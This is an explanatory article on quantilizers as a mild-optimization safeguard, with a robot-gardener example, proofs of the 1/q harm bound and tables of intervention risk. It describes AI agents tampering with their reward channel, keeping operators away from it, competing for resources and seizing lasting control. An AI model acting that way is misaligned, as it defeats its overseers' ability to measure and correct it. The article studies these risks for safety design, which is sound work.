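# Quantilizers and mild optimization as a safeguard against AI agents intervening in their own reward

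## What is a quantilizer, and what is it meant to prevent?

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to choose its actions partly at random. Its designers start with a range of actions they broadly trust, such as those a competent person might take in the same position, each weighted by how likely that person is to take it. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction (the best tenth, say), and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent may choose an action that nobody wanted because it scores best on the agent's own measure of reward, and in an extreme case that action seizes or falsifies the measure itself.

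### Agents, rewards and the equipment in between

An agent is a program that receives observations and takes actions, and its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number, called the reward, and learns from experience which actions bring more of it. In any real installation, the reward reaches the agent through physical equipment such as a sensor, a cable or a memory chip, and often through a person at a keyboard, though diagrams usually show only an arrow from the world to the agent.

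Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University illustrated this in an article that The Decoder carried in October 2022. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The example is easier to work with if the box displays only the health of a public garden and the agent is a robot gardener.

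*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward as a function that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. This function is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent uses a proxy reward, an approximation that developers often build by fitting a neural network to people's choices between alternatives. For the robot gardener, the proxy reward is the number that arrives through the camera, and the true reward is the score the designers would give the day's work if they knew all of its effects. An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the proxy reward doesn't count, so the true reward equals the proxy reward minus the hidden cost.

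Hidden costs often arise because the designers measured the wrong thing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and ran up its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. The scoring equipment worked perfectly, and a better scoring rule might have fixed the problem. An intervention, by contrast, is an action or plan that takes control of or falsifies the process that supplies the reward. Even holding a card with "1.00" written on it between the box and the camera counts as one. The box in the story is assumed to be accurate, so improving it would not help.

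### Why a capable maximizer would intervene

A maximizer is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced maximizer would probably tamper with its reward, and that accurate rewards during training would not prevent this.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees. The designers want the agent to act on the first. But the best action depends on which hypothesis is right, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to find out, and it can do so easily by putting a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the card and not the box, which refutes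 the first hypothesis but not the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as distinguishing a message from what it refers to. A large reward may mean that the garden is thriving, or the sending of the reward may itself be the goal, and no observation can rule out the second possibility.

A card that an operator can pull down is of little use to an agent that maximizes its reward over many years. The plan with the highest expected reward would also keep operators away from the camera, and then guard against rarer accidents, such as the asteroids and cosmic rays that Cohen and Hutter mention in their article for The Decoder. They conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little further.

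That is a drastic conclusion, and it needs six assumptions. Cohen went through them in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay a little now for information that improves its later choices. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.
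3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program does have such a bias, since "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that judges chess games.
4. The experiment costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent's actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control of its reward.
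6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents at a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the experiment and learn its result, and the last two imply that a bad goal will lead to disaster.

Designers could try to train the agent out of the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees by holding up cards themselves and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that a slightly longer hypothesis would survive, namely that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough training of this kind might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously, and he would like people to study whether that can work.

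A more basic objection, made in Alex Turner's post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, is that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that pursue reward at all. Training selects policies that happened to score well, and those policies need not aim for reward. Evolution looks like a precedent, since it selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not make that their main aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and cannot test adaptations in advance. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can try out policies on situations that have not happened yet. He also points to agents that must work out new goals as they go. A program that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, probably the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to tamper with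 that observation.

This answer is persuasive for agents that keep learning what is wanted of them after deployment. It is less persuasive for a system whose training has fixed one narrow goal, as Cohen grants when he exempts the chess program. The argument also concerns agents more capable than any that existed when he and his co-authors wrote it. It gives a reason to look for designs in which the agent does not automatically carry out the most rewarding plan.

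### Three agents, one list

Suppose the designers have watched human gardeners long enough to know how often they do each of ten things on a given morning. These frequencies form the base distribution, *D*, which is the trusted probability distribution over actions from which a quantilizer samples. Taylor writes it as γ, and it can also range over whole policies. The table gives invented figures for the ten actions and shows how likely each of three agents is to choose each one.

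| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Imitator (same as *D*) | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a card reading "1.00" in front of the camera | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Spray a pesticide that drains into a neighbour's pond | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Mend the irrigation pipe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| Cut out diseased branches | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
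| Mulch the beds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Water by hand | 0.65 | 0.65 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Pull weeds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Mow the lawn | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep the paths | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The maximizer chooses the card and does not tend the garden. The imitator is a model that predicts what the gardeners would do and does the same, so it is idle on some mornings and tampers with the camera on one in a hundred. Its true reward averages about 0.61.

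The quantilizer works down the list from the highest proxy reward until the actions it has kept account for a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability. If the last action would take the total past *q*, only the part of its probability needed to reach *q* counts. With *q* = 0.1, the last action it keeps is mending the pipe, because 1%, 2% and 7% add up to 10%. It then divides each of those probabilities by *q* so that they add up to one. The resulting agent mends the pipe on seven mornings in ten and earns an average true reward of about 0.74, more than either of the other agents. It also puts up the card on one morning in ten, which is ten times as often as the gardeners do.

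Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the card does. Here the harm is a day's neglect. If the first row represented the permanent kind of intervention that Cohen and his co-authors have in mind, a one-in-ten chance of it would be a terrible risk, and the imitator would be much safer.

Carey notes that the other two agents are the extreme cases of the quantilizer. At *q* = 1, it keeps the whole list and imitates. As *q* approaches zero, it settles on the best action that has any probability under the base distribution *D*. It is still not quite an unrestricted maximizer, because it never takes an action that has zero probability under *D*. If the gardeners would never put a card in front of the camera, no quantilizer would do so at any value of *q*.

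### Where the idea came from

Taylor described the design in a September 2015 post and in a paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. It does not single out reward tampering.

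The paper offers quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A well-known problem with satisficing is that an agent can get a good-enough result by building a maximizer and giving it the task. A quantilizer avoids this problem to the extent that the people whose actions make up the base distribution seldom build maximizers.

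Taylor has a similar hope for harmful plans in general, that plans which are bizarre under the base distribution should stay rare even when the proxy reward rates them very highly. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common, so that fewer people live long enough to develop cancer. A carelessly stated goal might score that plan well, but hardly any medical researcher would pursue it, so a quantilizer that draws on the conduct of medical researchers is unlikely to either. Seizing control of resources would be rare for the same reason. With luck, so would taking over the process that supplies the reward, although the proxy reward ranks a successful takeover at the very top.

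Cohen and his co-authors list quantilizing as one of five possible ways around their own argument, along with imitation, short planning horizons, risk aversion, and inferring goals from human behaviour. In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes it as imitating a person when they are doing better than usual, for instance above their 80th or 90th percentile. He regards pure imitation as the safest course and quantilizing as a way to get more useful work out of an agent without going all the way to maximization. GreaterWrong's community reference page *Quantilization*, however, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

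### Two quantities

A quantilizer's protection against interventions depends mainly on two numbers. The first is the quantile fraction *q*, the share of the base distribution's probability that the agent keeps. The second is the intervention probability *p*, the chance that a single draw from the base distribution is an intervention of any kind. In the garden, *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.01. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. A smaller *q* therefore weakens the guarantee, though it yields more proxy reward.

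The designers choose *q*, but *p* is a property of the base distribution, so they can only estimate it, and small values are hard to measure. Someone who watched the gardeners for fifty mornings and saw no tampering could not tell whether they tamper once in a hundred mornings or once in a million.

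## How does sampling from the top fraction bound harm?

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution *D* does, however high the action's proxy reward. This cap implies a cap on expected harm, which in turn implies a cap on the chance that the agent intervenes in its own reward.

### The definition in full

Write *D*(*a*) for the probability that the base distribution gives to an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the *q*-quantilizer gives to it. As the quantilizer works down its ranked list, with ties in any order, the action at which the running total of probability under *D* first reaches *q* is the threshold action. Let *K* stand for the total probability, under *D*, of all the actions above it. Then:

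- *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*) / *q* for each action above the threshold action
- *Q*(*a*) = 1 − *K* / *q* for the threshold action
- *Q*(*a*) = 0 for each action below the threshold action

In the garden with *q* = 0.25, the card, the pesticide, the pipe and the diseased branches together account for 20% of *D*. Mulching would take the total to 30%, so it is the threshold action. The four actions above it get probabilities of 4%, 8%, 28% and 40%. Mulching gets the remaining 20%, because only half of its 10% share of *D* fits within the top 25%.

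The top fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions or the level of reward. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on GreaterWrong, worried that a very clever agent could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This would not make the dangerous action more likely, because a thousand ways of putting up the card would still share the 1% that the gardeners give to card tricks. A rule based on reward would be much less safe. An agent that kept every action within 5% of the best proxy reward would keep only the card and put it up every morning.

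Real agents have far too many possible actions to list, but they can quantilize by sampling. In a method described by one commenter on the same post, the agent draws many actions from a trusted policy, scores them with a model of the reward, and notes the score that only the top fraction exceeds. It then keeps drawing until an action beats that score. Such an agent only approximates *Q*, and Carey points out that its performance may therefore fall short of the guarantee for *Q* itself.

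### From probabilities to expected cost

The cap on probabilities is the inequality

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q* for every action *a*.

The two sides are equal for actions above the threshold action, and the left side is zero for actions below it. At the threshold action, the running total reaches *q*, so *K* + *D*(*a*) is at least *q*, and *D*(*a*) is at least *q* − *K*. Dividing by *q* shows that *D*(*a*) / *q* is at least 1 − *K* / *q*, which is the probability the quantilizer gives to this action.

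Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. It could be the hidden cost, the number of people hurt, or how much worse the action leaves things than doing nothing would. Multiply both sides of the inequality by *c*(*a*) and add up over all actions:

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1 / *q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. The step fails if costs can be negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

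In the garden, only two actions have a hidden harm, 0.60 for the card and 0.40 for the pesticide. The gardeners' average harm is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.014 a morning. The 0.1-quantilizer's average is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.14, ten times as much, which is the most the bound allows.

Carey uses the result to show that if the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most *k*, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus *k* / *q*. For the robot gardener, this lower bound is 0.875 − 0.14 = 0.735.

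The proxy reward determines which actions the quantilizer keeps, but the proof doesn't use it, so the cap is the same for any ranking, even one that a faulty measure has reversed. The cap also holds however capable the agent is. A better planner may notice that some obscure action would bring a huge reward and move it to the top of the list, but unlike a maximizer, it cannot choose that action more than 1/*q* times as often as sampling from *D* would produce it.

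### The chance of an intervention

If every intervention has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of choosing an intervention. This probability is *p* under the base distribution, so it is at most *p* / *q* under the quantilizer.

Suppose that one draw in a million from *D* is an intervention (*p* = 0.000001) and that the agent keeps the top 1% (*q* = 0.01). The chance that the agent chooses an intervention is then at most one in ten thousand. An imitator would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, so the agent's extra proxy reward comes with up to a hundredfold increase in risk. These figures are for a single draw, which may be one action or a policy for a whole task.

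The designers need only a trustworthy upper limit on *p* for this to work. They do not have to foresee the interventions the agent might discover, and the agent does not need a detector for them. This is the main attraction of the approach, because a list of forbidden interventions would protect only against the ones the designers had thought of.

### Why interventions reach the upper limit

A quantilizer's actual harm may be far below the upper bound of 1/*q* times the expected harm of its base distribution. If hidden harm were unrelated to proxy reward, the top-ranked actions would be no more harmful on average than the rest, and the quantilizer would do only about as much harm as the base distribution.

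The assumption that harmful actions rank near the top is about right for interventions, because a successful intervention scores well by definition. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) gives a simple example. An agent moves around a grid in which goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. If the agent ranks the tiles by observed reward, the corrupt tile comes first.

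When an agent plans far ahead, its highest-ranked actions may also be the most dangerous, because the plans most likely to succeed keep people from interfering. Cohen and others repeat this point in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024).

Suppose, then, that every intervention has a higher expected proxy reward than every honest action. If *p* is no larger than *q*, the quantilizer keeps all the interventions whole and multiplies the probability of each by 1/*q*, so the chance of choosing one is exactly *p* / *q*. If *p* is larger than *q*, the running total reaches *q* before the list gets to a single honest action, and the agent is certain to intervene. Both cases fit one formula:

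chance of an intervention = min(1, *p* / *q*).

Some interventions will not rank in the top fraction. A botched attempt that the operators would soon notice has a low expected reward, so a quantilizer may exclude it. An agent that does not understand its own reward equipment may also underrate an intervention that would have worked. In both cases, the chance of choosing an intervention is below *p* / *q*. But as agents get better at predicting the results of their actions, more of the workable interventions will rank in the top fraction, and the chance of choosing one will approach *p* / *q*. For a capable agent, *p* / *q* is therefore a reasonable estimate rather than a remote worst case.

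### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best of the many ways to stay close to a trusted distribution, under one assumption about the hidden cost. In a survey of open problems in AI alignment, Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe this assumption as adversarial: the hidden cost is whatever would be worst for the agent, as long as it stays low on average under the base distribution.

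The proof has two steps. A strategy *S* is any rule that gives each action *a* a probability *S*(*a*). Its probability ratio for an action is *S*(*a*) / *D*(*a*), and *t* is the largest of these ratios. Suppose an opponent who knows the strategy assigns the hidden costs, which must average *k* under *D*. The opponent can give the action with the largest ratio a cost of *k* / *D*(*a*) and every other action a cost of zero. The average under *D* is then *k*, as required, and the strategy's expected cost is *S*(*a*) × *k* / *D*(*a*), which is *t* × *k*. No assignment of costs can do more damage, by the same argument that gave the quantilizer's bound, so the guarantee that a strategy offers depends only on its largest ratio. If the strategy ever takes an action that has zero probability under *D*, it offers no guarantee, because the opponent can make that action as costly as they like without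 changing the average.

The second step is to find the strategy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose largest ratio is at most 1/*q*. This limit gives each action a probability ceiling of *D*(*a*) / *q*. If a strategy leaves a high-ranking action below its ceiling while giving probability to a lower-ranking one, moving some of that probability to the higher action raises the expected proxy reward, or leaves it unchanged if the two actions tie. When no such move remains, the strategy is the *q*-quantilizer, which fills each action to its ceiling from the top of the ranking down until the probability runs out.

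One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks this theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general advice to keep an agent near a safe policy, which common training methods for language models already follow in some form. The commenter concludes that designers might as well quantilize if they can specify a policy they know to be safe but can say nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

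Quantilizing may be the best available strategy and still be a poor one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect the safety benefit of quantilizers to justify their significant loss of performance, which comes from restricting all of an agent's planning and execution. Taylor's theorem helps explain why the restriction has to be so broad. Designers who don't know which actions carry the hidden cost must apply the same cap on the probability ratio to harmless actions as to dangerous ones.

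Designers who do know something about which actions cause harm can sometimes improve on quantilizing. With interventions, they know at least that the successful ones rank near the top. Another reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles might be better than sampling from the top tenth. In the garden, an agent could discard the top 1% of *D* and sample from the next 10%. It would then never put up the card, and would spray the pesticide on 20% of mornings, mend the pipe on 70% and cut out diseased branches on 10%. Its average proxy reward would fall from 0.875 to 0.855, but its true reward would rise from about 0.74 to about 0.78.

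This does not contradict the theorem, since the agent's largest probability ratio is still ten and it earns less proxy reward than the quantilizer. Its true reward is higher only because the worst action happens to be where the designers expected it. The reply to the reader's question was that the lower band would usually contain bad actions too, as it does here with the pesticide. A takeover with a moderate chance of failure could also have an expected reward within the lower band, and then discarding the top of the list would not remove it. Discarding the top seems worthwhile as an extra precaution, but it doesn't guarantee protection against interventions that rank lower.

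### Why a penalty for unusual actions is not enough

A more familiar way to combine reward with caution is to add them together. The agent could score each action by its proxy reward plus a bonus for being likely under *D*, and take the action with the best total. A common form of the score is

*U*(*a*) + λ log *D*(*a*),

where *U*(*a*) is the proxy reward and λ is a positive number that sets the weight on caution. Since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, the score penalizes rare actions.

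Such an agent settles on one action and takes it every time, so its probability ratio for that action is 1 / *D*(*a*), which can be enormous. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.05, the card scores 0.77 in the garden and mending the pipe scores 0.72. The agent therefore puts up the card every morning, a hundred times as often as the gardeners do. With λ = 0.1, mending the pipe scores 0.58 and the card scores 0.54, so the agent mends the pipe every morning. That is an excellent result, but the designers could not have known in advance that 0.1 was a safe weight and 0.05 was not. Mending the pipe every morning also has a weaker guarantee than the quantilizer's. The gardeners do it only 7% of the time, so if all the hidden harm came from mending the pipe, the agent would cause about fourteen times their average.

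These ratios are modest because the garden has only ten actions. A robot that can turn its wheel to any angle has infinitely many, and under a smooth base distribution each exact angle has probability zero. Carey shows that any agent that picks a single best action here can cause unlimited hidden harm, even if its score includes a reward for imitation. In 2019, every published algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with imitation used, to his knowledge, a variation on a weighted sum. Their designers did not build them to handle errors in the reward.

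The same objection explains why a quantilizer chooses at random instead of always taking the action at the 95th percentile, which another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* asked about. Always taking that action would avoid the very top of the list, but the outcome would depend entirely on one action. A quantilizer spreads its choices so that every action above the threshold has the same probability ratio, and the imagined opponent gains nothing by singling one out. The weighted sum is weak because it scores actions one at a time. A penalty on the agent's whole distribution of actions can leave the agent choosing at random, and needs a separate analysis.

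### The damage that one intervention can do

The bound *p* / *q* limits how often a quantilizer intervenes, but not how severe each intervention is. If the agent draws a plan to lock the operators out of the building, it carries out that plan as fully as any other. If the plan is to build a maximizer and hand over control, the maximizer need not quantilize.

The bound on expected cost accounts for the size of the damage, but it may be too loose to be reassuring. Suppose that a good morning's gardening is worth 1 and a permanent takeover has a hidden cost of a billion. If one draw in a million from *D* is a takeover, the base distribution already has an expected hidden cost of 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer may have one of 100,000. The bound still holds, but nobody should run either agent. MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly when the everyday actions in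 the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value.

The bound applies separately to every kind of intervention. If only one intervention in a thousand under *D* is a lasting takeover and the rest are petty tricks like the card, the probability of a takeover is one in a billion under *D* and at most one in ten million under a 0.01-quantilizer. So the quantilizer does not favour the most destructive plan merely because that plan scores highest. If all the interventions fall entirely within the top fraction, the ratio of petty tricks to takeovers is the same as under *D*.

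The protection this gives depends on the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues see the main problem with quantilizers as finding a base distribution from which a random draw is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is still likely to solve the task. The safety requirement can be very strict for interventions. If designers will accept a one-in-a-million chance of an intervention and want to sample from the top 1%, they need a base distribution in which the probability of an intervention, *p*, is at most one in a hundred million.

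## What happens as the quantile tightens?

Each time designers halve the quantile fraction *q*, a capable quantilizer becomes twice as likely to choose an intervention, until *q* reaches the intervention probability *p*. From then on, the agent can choose only interventions. The table applies the formula min(1, *p* / *q*) to a base distribution in which one draw in a million is an intervention. The last column shows what designers gain by accepting this risk, which is how far the honest actions that the agent keeps exceed the average action in proxy reward. This gain is measured in standard deviations and assumes that honest actions' rewards follow a bell curve.

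| Quantile fraction *q* | Chance of an intervention | Average gain from honest actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.000001 | certain | no honest actions left |
| 0.0000001 | certain | no honest actions left |

The last two rows look alike but are not equally bad. When *q* falls below *p*, the agent starts to discard the less rewarding interventions, so it no longer picks among kinds of intervention in the same proportions as the base distribution *D*. Suppose one intervention in a thousand is a lasting takeover and takeovers have the highest expected reward. The chance of a takeover is then one in a thousand at *q* = 0.000001 and one in a hundred at *q* = 0.0000001.

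### Weighing the gain against the risk

Each step down the table multiplies the risk by ten but adds less gain than the step before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that, for bell curves, the best of *N* independent draws exceeds the mean by at most √(2 log *N*) standard deviations on average. The same limit applies to a quantilizer, with 1/*q* in place of *N*. To double the limit, designers would have to lower *q* from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million.

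The gain from lowering *q* depends on the reward distribution. It is smaller when the reward is capped, as with a camera that never records more than 1, and larger when rare successes are worth far more than typical results, as in a job where one brilliant idea is worth a hundred ordinary days. A trained agent also doesn't always achieve the gain. In Carey's experiments, the proxy reward rose as *q* fell in two tasks but showed no clear trend in the third.

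Carey's guarantee, the expected proxy reward minus *k* / *q*, measures gain and risk in the same units. For the robot gardener, *k* (the expected hidden cost under *D*) is 0.014, which gives the following values.

| *q* | Expected proxy reward | *k* / *q* | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.014 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.028 | 0.717 |
| 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.070 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.140 | 0.735 |
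| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.280 | 0.620 |

The best choice is *q* = 0.2. At 0.05, the robot does barely better than an imitator. At 0.03, it no longer mends the pipe at all, and the guarantee drops to 0.47. The proxy reward keeps rising as *q* shrinks, so a designer who watched only the camera's number would see steady improvement.

A short calculation locates the best *q* in general. Write *m* for the average proxy reward of the actions the agent keeps and *u* for the proxy reward of the threshold action. Widening the top fraction by a sliver lets in actions worth *u*, which lowers the average at a rate of (*m* − *u*) / *q*. It also shrinks the cost term, at a rate of *k* / *q*². The two effects cancel when

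*q* (*m* − *u*) = *k*.

The left side is the amount by which actions from *D* exceed the threshold reward, averaged over all of *D*, with actions below the threshold counting as zero. It grows as *q* grows. In the garden, it is 0.0075 when cutting out diseased branches is the threshold action and 0.0175 when mulching is. Since 0.014 is between these values, the robot should keep the top 20%, which includes all of the branch-cutting and none of the mulching.

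The same condition determines when imitation is best. At *q* = 1, the left side reaches its maximum, which is the gap between the average proxy reward and the worst one. In the garden this gap is about 0.22. If the designers cannot rule out an expected hidden cost above that, no amount of selection raises the proxy reward enough to offset the extra risk, and copying the gardeners gives the best guarantee. Imitation is therefore best when the trusted actions all score about the same, or when hidden costs are large. An intermediate *q* is best when fairly common actions score well above average and hidden costs are small. Pushing *q* towards zero never gives the best guarantee if *k* is above zero and rewards have a ceiling, because *k* / *q* grows without limit.

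With interventions, *k* is roughly *p* times the damage that one intervention does, so the best *q* depends heavily on that damage. If reward follows the bell curve again, *p* is one in a million, and interventions account for all the hidden cost, then the best *q* is about 0.3% when an intervention does as much damage as losing 1,000 standard deviations of ordinary reward. The best *q* rises to 18% at 100,000 standard deviations and to 82% at a million, which is close to imitation.

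A permanent takeover would surely do more harm than that, which favours the cautious end of the scale unless *p* is tiny. Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways around their argument, including quantilizing, and have concerns about all of them, but two of the researchers, Cohen and Hutter, have since defended pure imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they go through six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could drive humanity extinct, and explain where they think each goes wrong. Their defence does not extend to an agent that selects the most rewarding of the imitated actions.

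### When the top fraction is mostly harmful

All of this assumes that there are good actions between the mediocre ones and the harmful ones. In the favourable case, most actions have low proxy reward and low hidden cost, a smaller group has higher reward and still low cost, and a very small group has the highest reward and an enormous cost. A quantilizer does well if the top fraction *q* consists mainly of the middle group. The agent mostly takes mediocre actions if *q* is too large, and has only the harmful ones left to choose from if *q* is too small.

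The chart can also have no middle band. If every way of getting a high proxy reward has a high hidden cost, no value of *q* will help, because the problem is in the proxy.

Something close to this happens when a task is very hard. Let *s* be the probability that one draw from *D* is an honest plan that succeeds, and suppose that interventions rank above honest successes, which rank above everything else. A quantilizer that keeps exactly these two groups will intervene with probability *p* / (*p* + *s*). If *p* is one in a million and *s* is one in ten thousand, the agent succeeds honestly about 99% of the time. But if the task is to cure a disease that no medical researcher has been able to cure, *s* might be one in a hundred million, and interventions would outnumber honest cures by a hundred to one. No choice of *q* improves that ratio, because lowering *q* removes the cures first and raising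 it adds only failures.

So a quantilizer is useful only for tasks that trusted people would accomplish honestly far more often than they would fake. Designers can raise the share of honest successes by asking for a modest result, supplying the tools for it, and letting the reward stop rising once the job is done, so that many ordinary plans reach the top score. Lowering *q* does not make up for a task that is too hard for those people to accomplish honestly.

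### The knob objection

Designers who accept a risk *r* can solve for the fraction they need. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) set the fraction to *c* / *r*, where *c* is the proxy's average error under the trusted distribution. They object that as designers lower the fraction, performance seems to improve while the risk grows, "until (possibly sudden) failure".

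An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what turning the knob can look like. A language model gives one of three answers to a question. Two are ordinary, each with a probability of 49%, and the third is a "hack" with a probability of 2%. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the faulty reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the ordinary answers the reward model is a good guide, yet the hack comes out on top. The example is about maximizing, but a quantilizer can use the same numbers:

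| *q* | Chance of the hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Cutting *q* from 1 to 0.5 helps a lot. Cutting it further raises the proxy reward by only 0.02, while the true quality falls by more than half. Below a *q* of about 0.064, the model would do better sampling at random from its base distribution.

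As *q* shrinks, *p* / *q* rises smoothly, but the failure can look sudden to developers, who see test results rather than probabilities. Suppose *p* is one in a million, and they cut *q* tenfold at a time and run a hundred tests at each setting. Their chance of seeing any intervention is 1% at *q* = 0.01, about 10% at 0.001, 63% at 0.0001, and nearly 100% at 0.00001. They would probably go through several settings that looked flawless and then meet the problem within one or two more. They could raise *q* again if interventions are petty tricks, but not if the first one locks them out.

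The probability of an intervention can also jump while *q* stays fixed. Once an agent learns that an intervention it had underrated would work, the plan moves into the top fraction and its probability rises from zero to 1/*q* times its share of *D*. Tests run before the agent learned this would not predict its behaviour afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about proxies in general: typical actions fall in a cluster free of reward tampering, while the top-scoring ones tend to be outliers that tamper or manipulate, and weak optimization may not reveal the outliers.

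The objection is right about the danger of tuning *q* by results. It is weaker against designers who fix *q* in advance from a sound upper limit on *p*, but safety then depends entirely on that limit. Demski and Garrabrant ask where designers would get the error estimate, the acceptable risk or the trusted distribution.

### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with few bits of choice?

A 2021 post in GreaterWrong's collection on quantilizing equates a quantilizer with an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. If this is correct, quantilizing might just be another form of an old and doubtful safety proposal, which is to let a powerful maximizer run but allow it to send out only a short message.

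In a long numbered list of random draws from *D*, about one draw in every 1/*q* belongs to the top fraction *q*, so a maximizer can identify one by its number using a little more than log₂(1/*q*) bits. At a *q* of one in a million, that is about 20 bits. A maximizer with that much output can therefore do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, so that any plan of *n* bits has a probability of roughly one in 2ⁿ or more, then a quantilizer with *q* somewhat below that probability must choose the best *n*-bit plan or one at least as good.

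Both halves of the argument compare how much reward the agents can get, but neither compares how much harm they do, and this weakens the argument. A maximizer that picks the best of *N* random draws from *D* can intervene only if at least one of the draws is an intervention, so it is at most *N* times as likely to intervene as a single draw. This is the quantilizer's bound with *N* in place of 1/*q*. Limiting a maximizer to a list of *N* trusted actions therefore makes it about as safe as a quantilizer, which doesn't count against quantilizers.

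Short messages are dangerous when their content is unrestricted. Twenty bits might be enough to tell a computer to run a maximizer already stored on a server. The converse half requires a base distribution in which such instructions are common because they are short, and nobody would trust that distribution. Human gardeners, for example, would very rarely choose the plan "build a maximizer", even though it is short.

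The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Ten bits may be negligible in a theory of performance, but they correspond to a factor of 1,024 in *q*, and hence in the bound on risk. The argument therefore does not prove that quantilizers are unsafe, but it does show that a small *q* gives the agent real optimizing power, and that the protection comes from *D* rather than from the agent's weakness.

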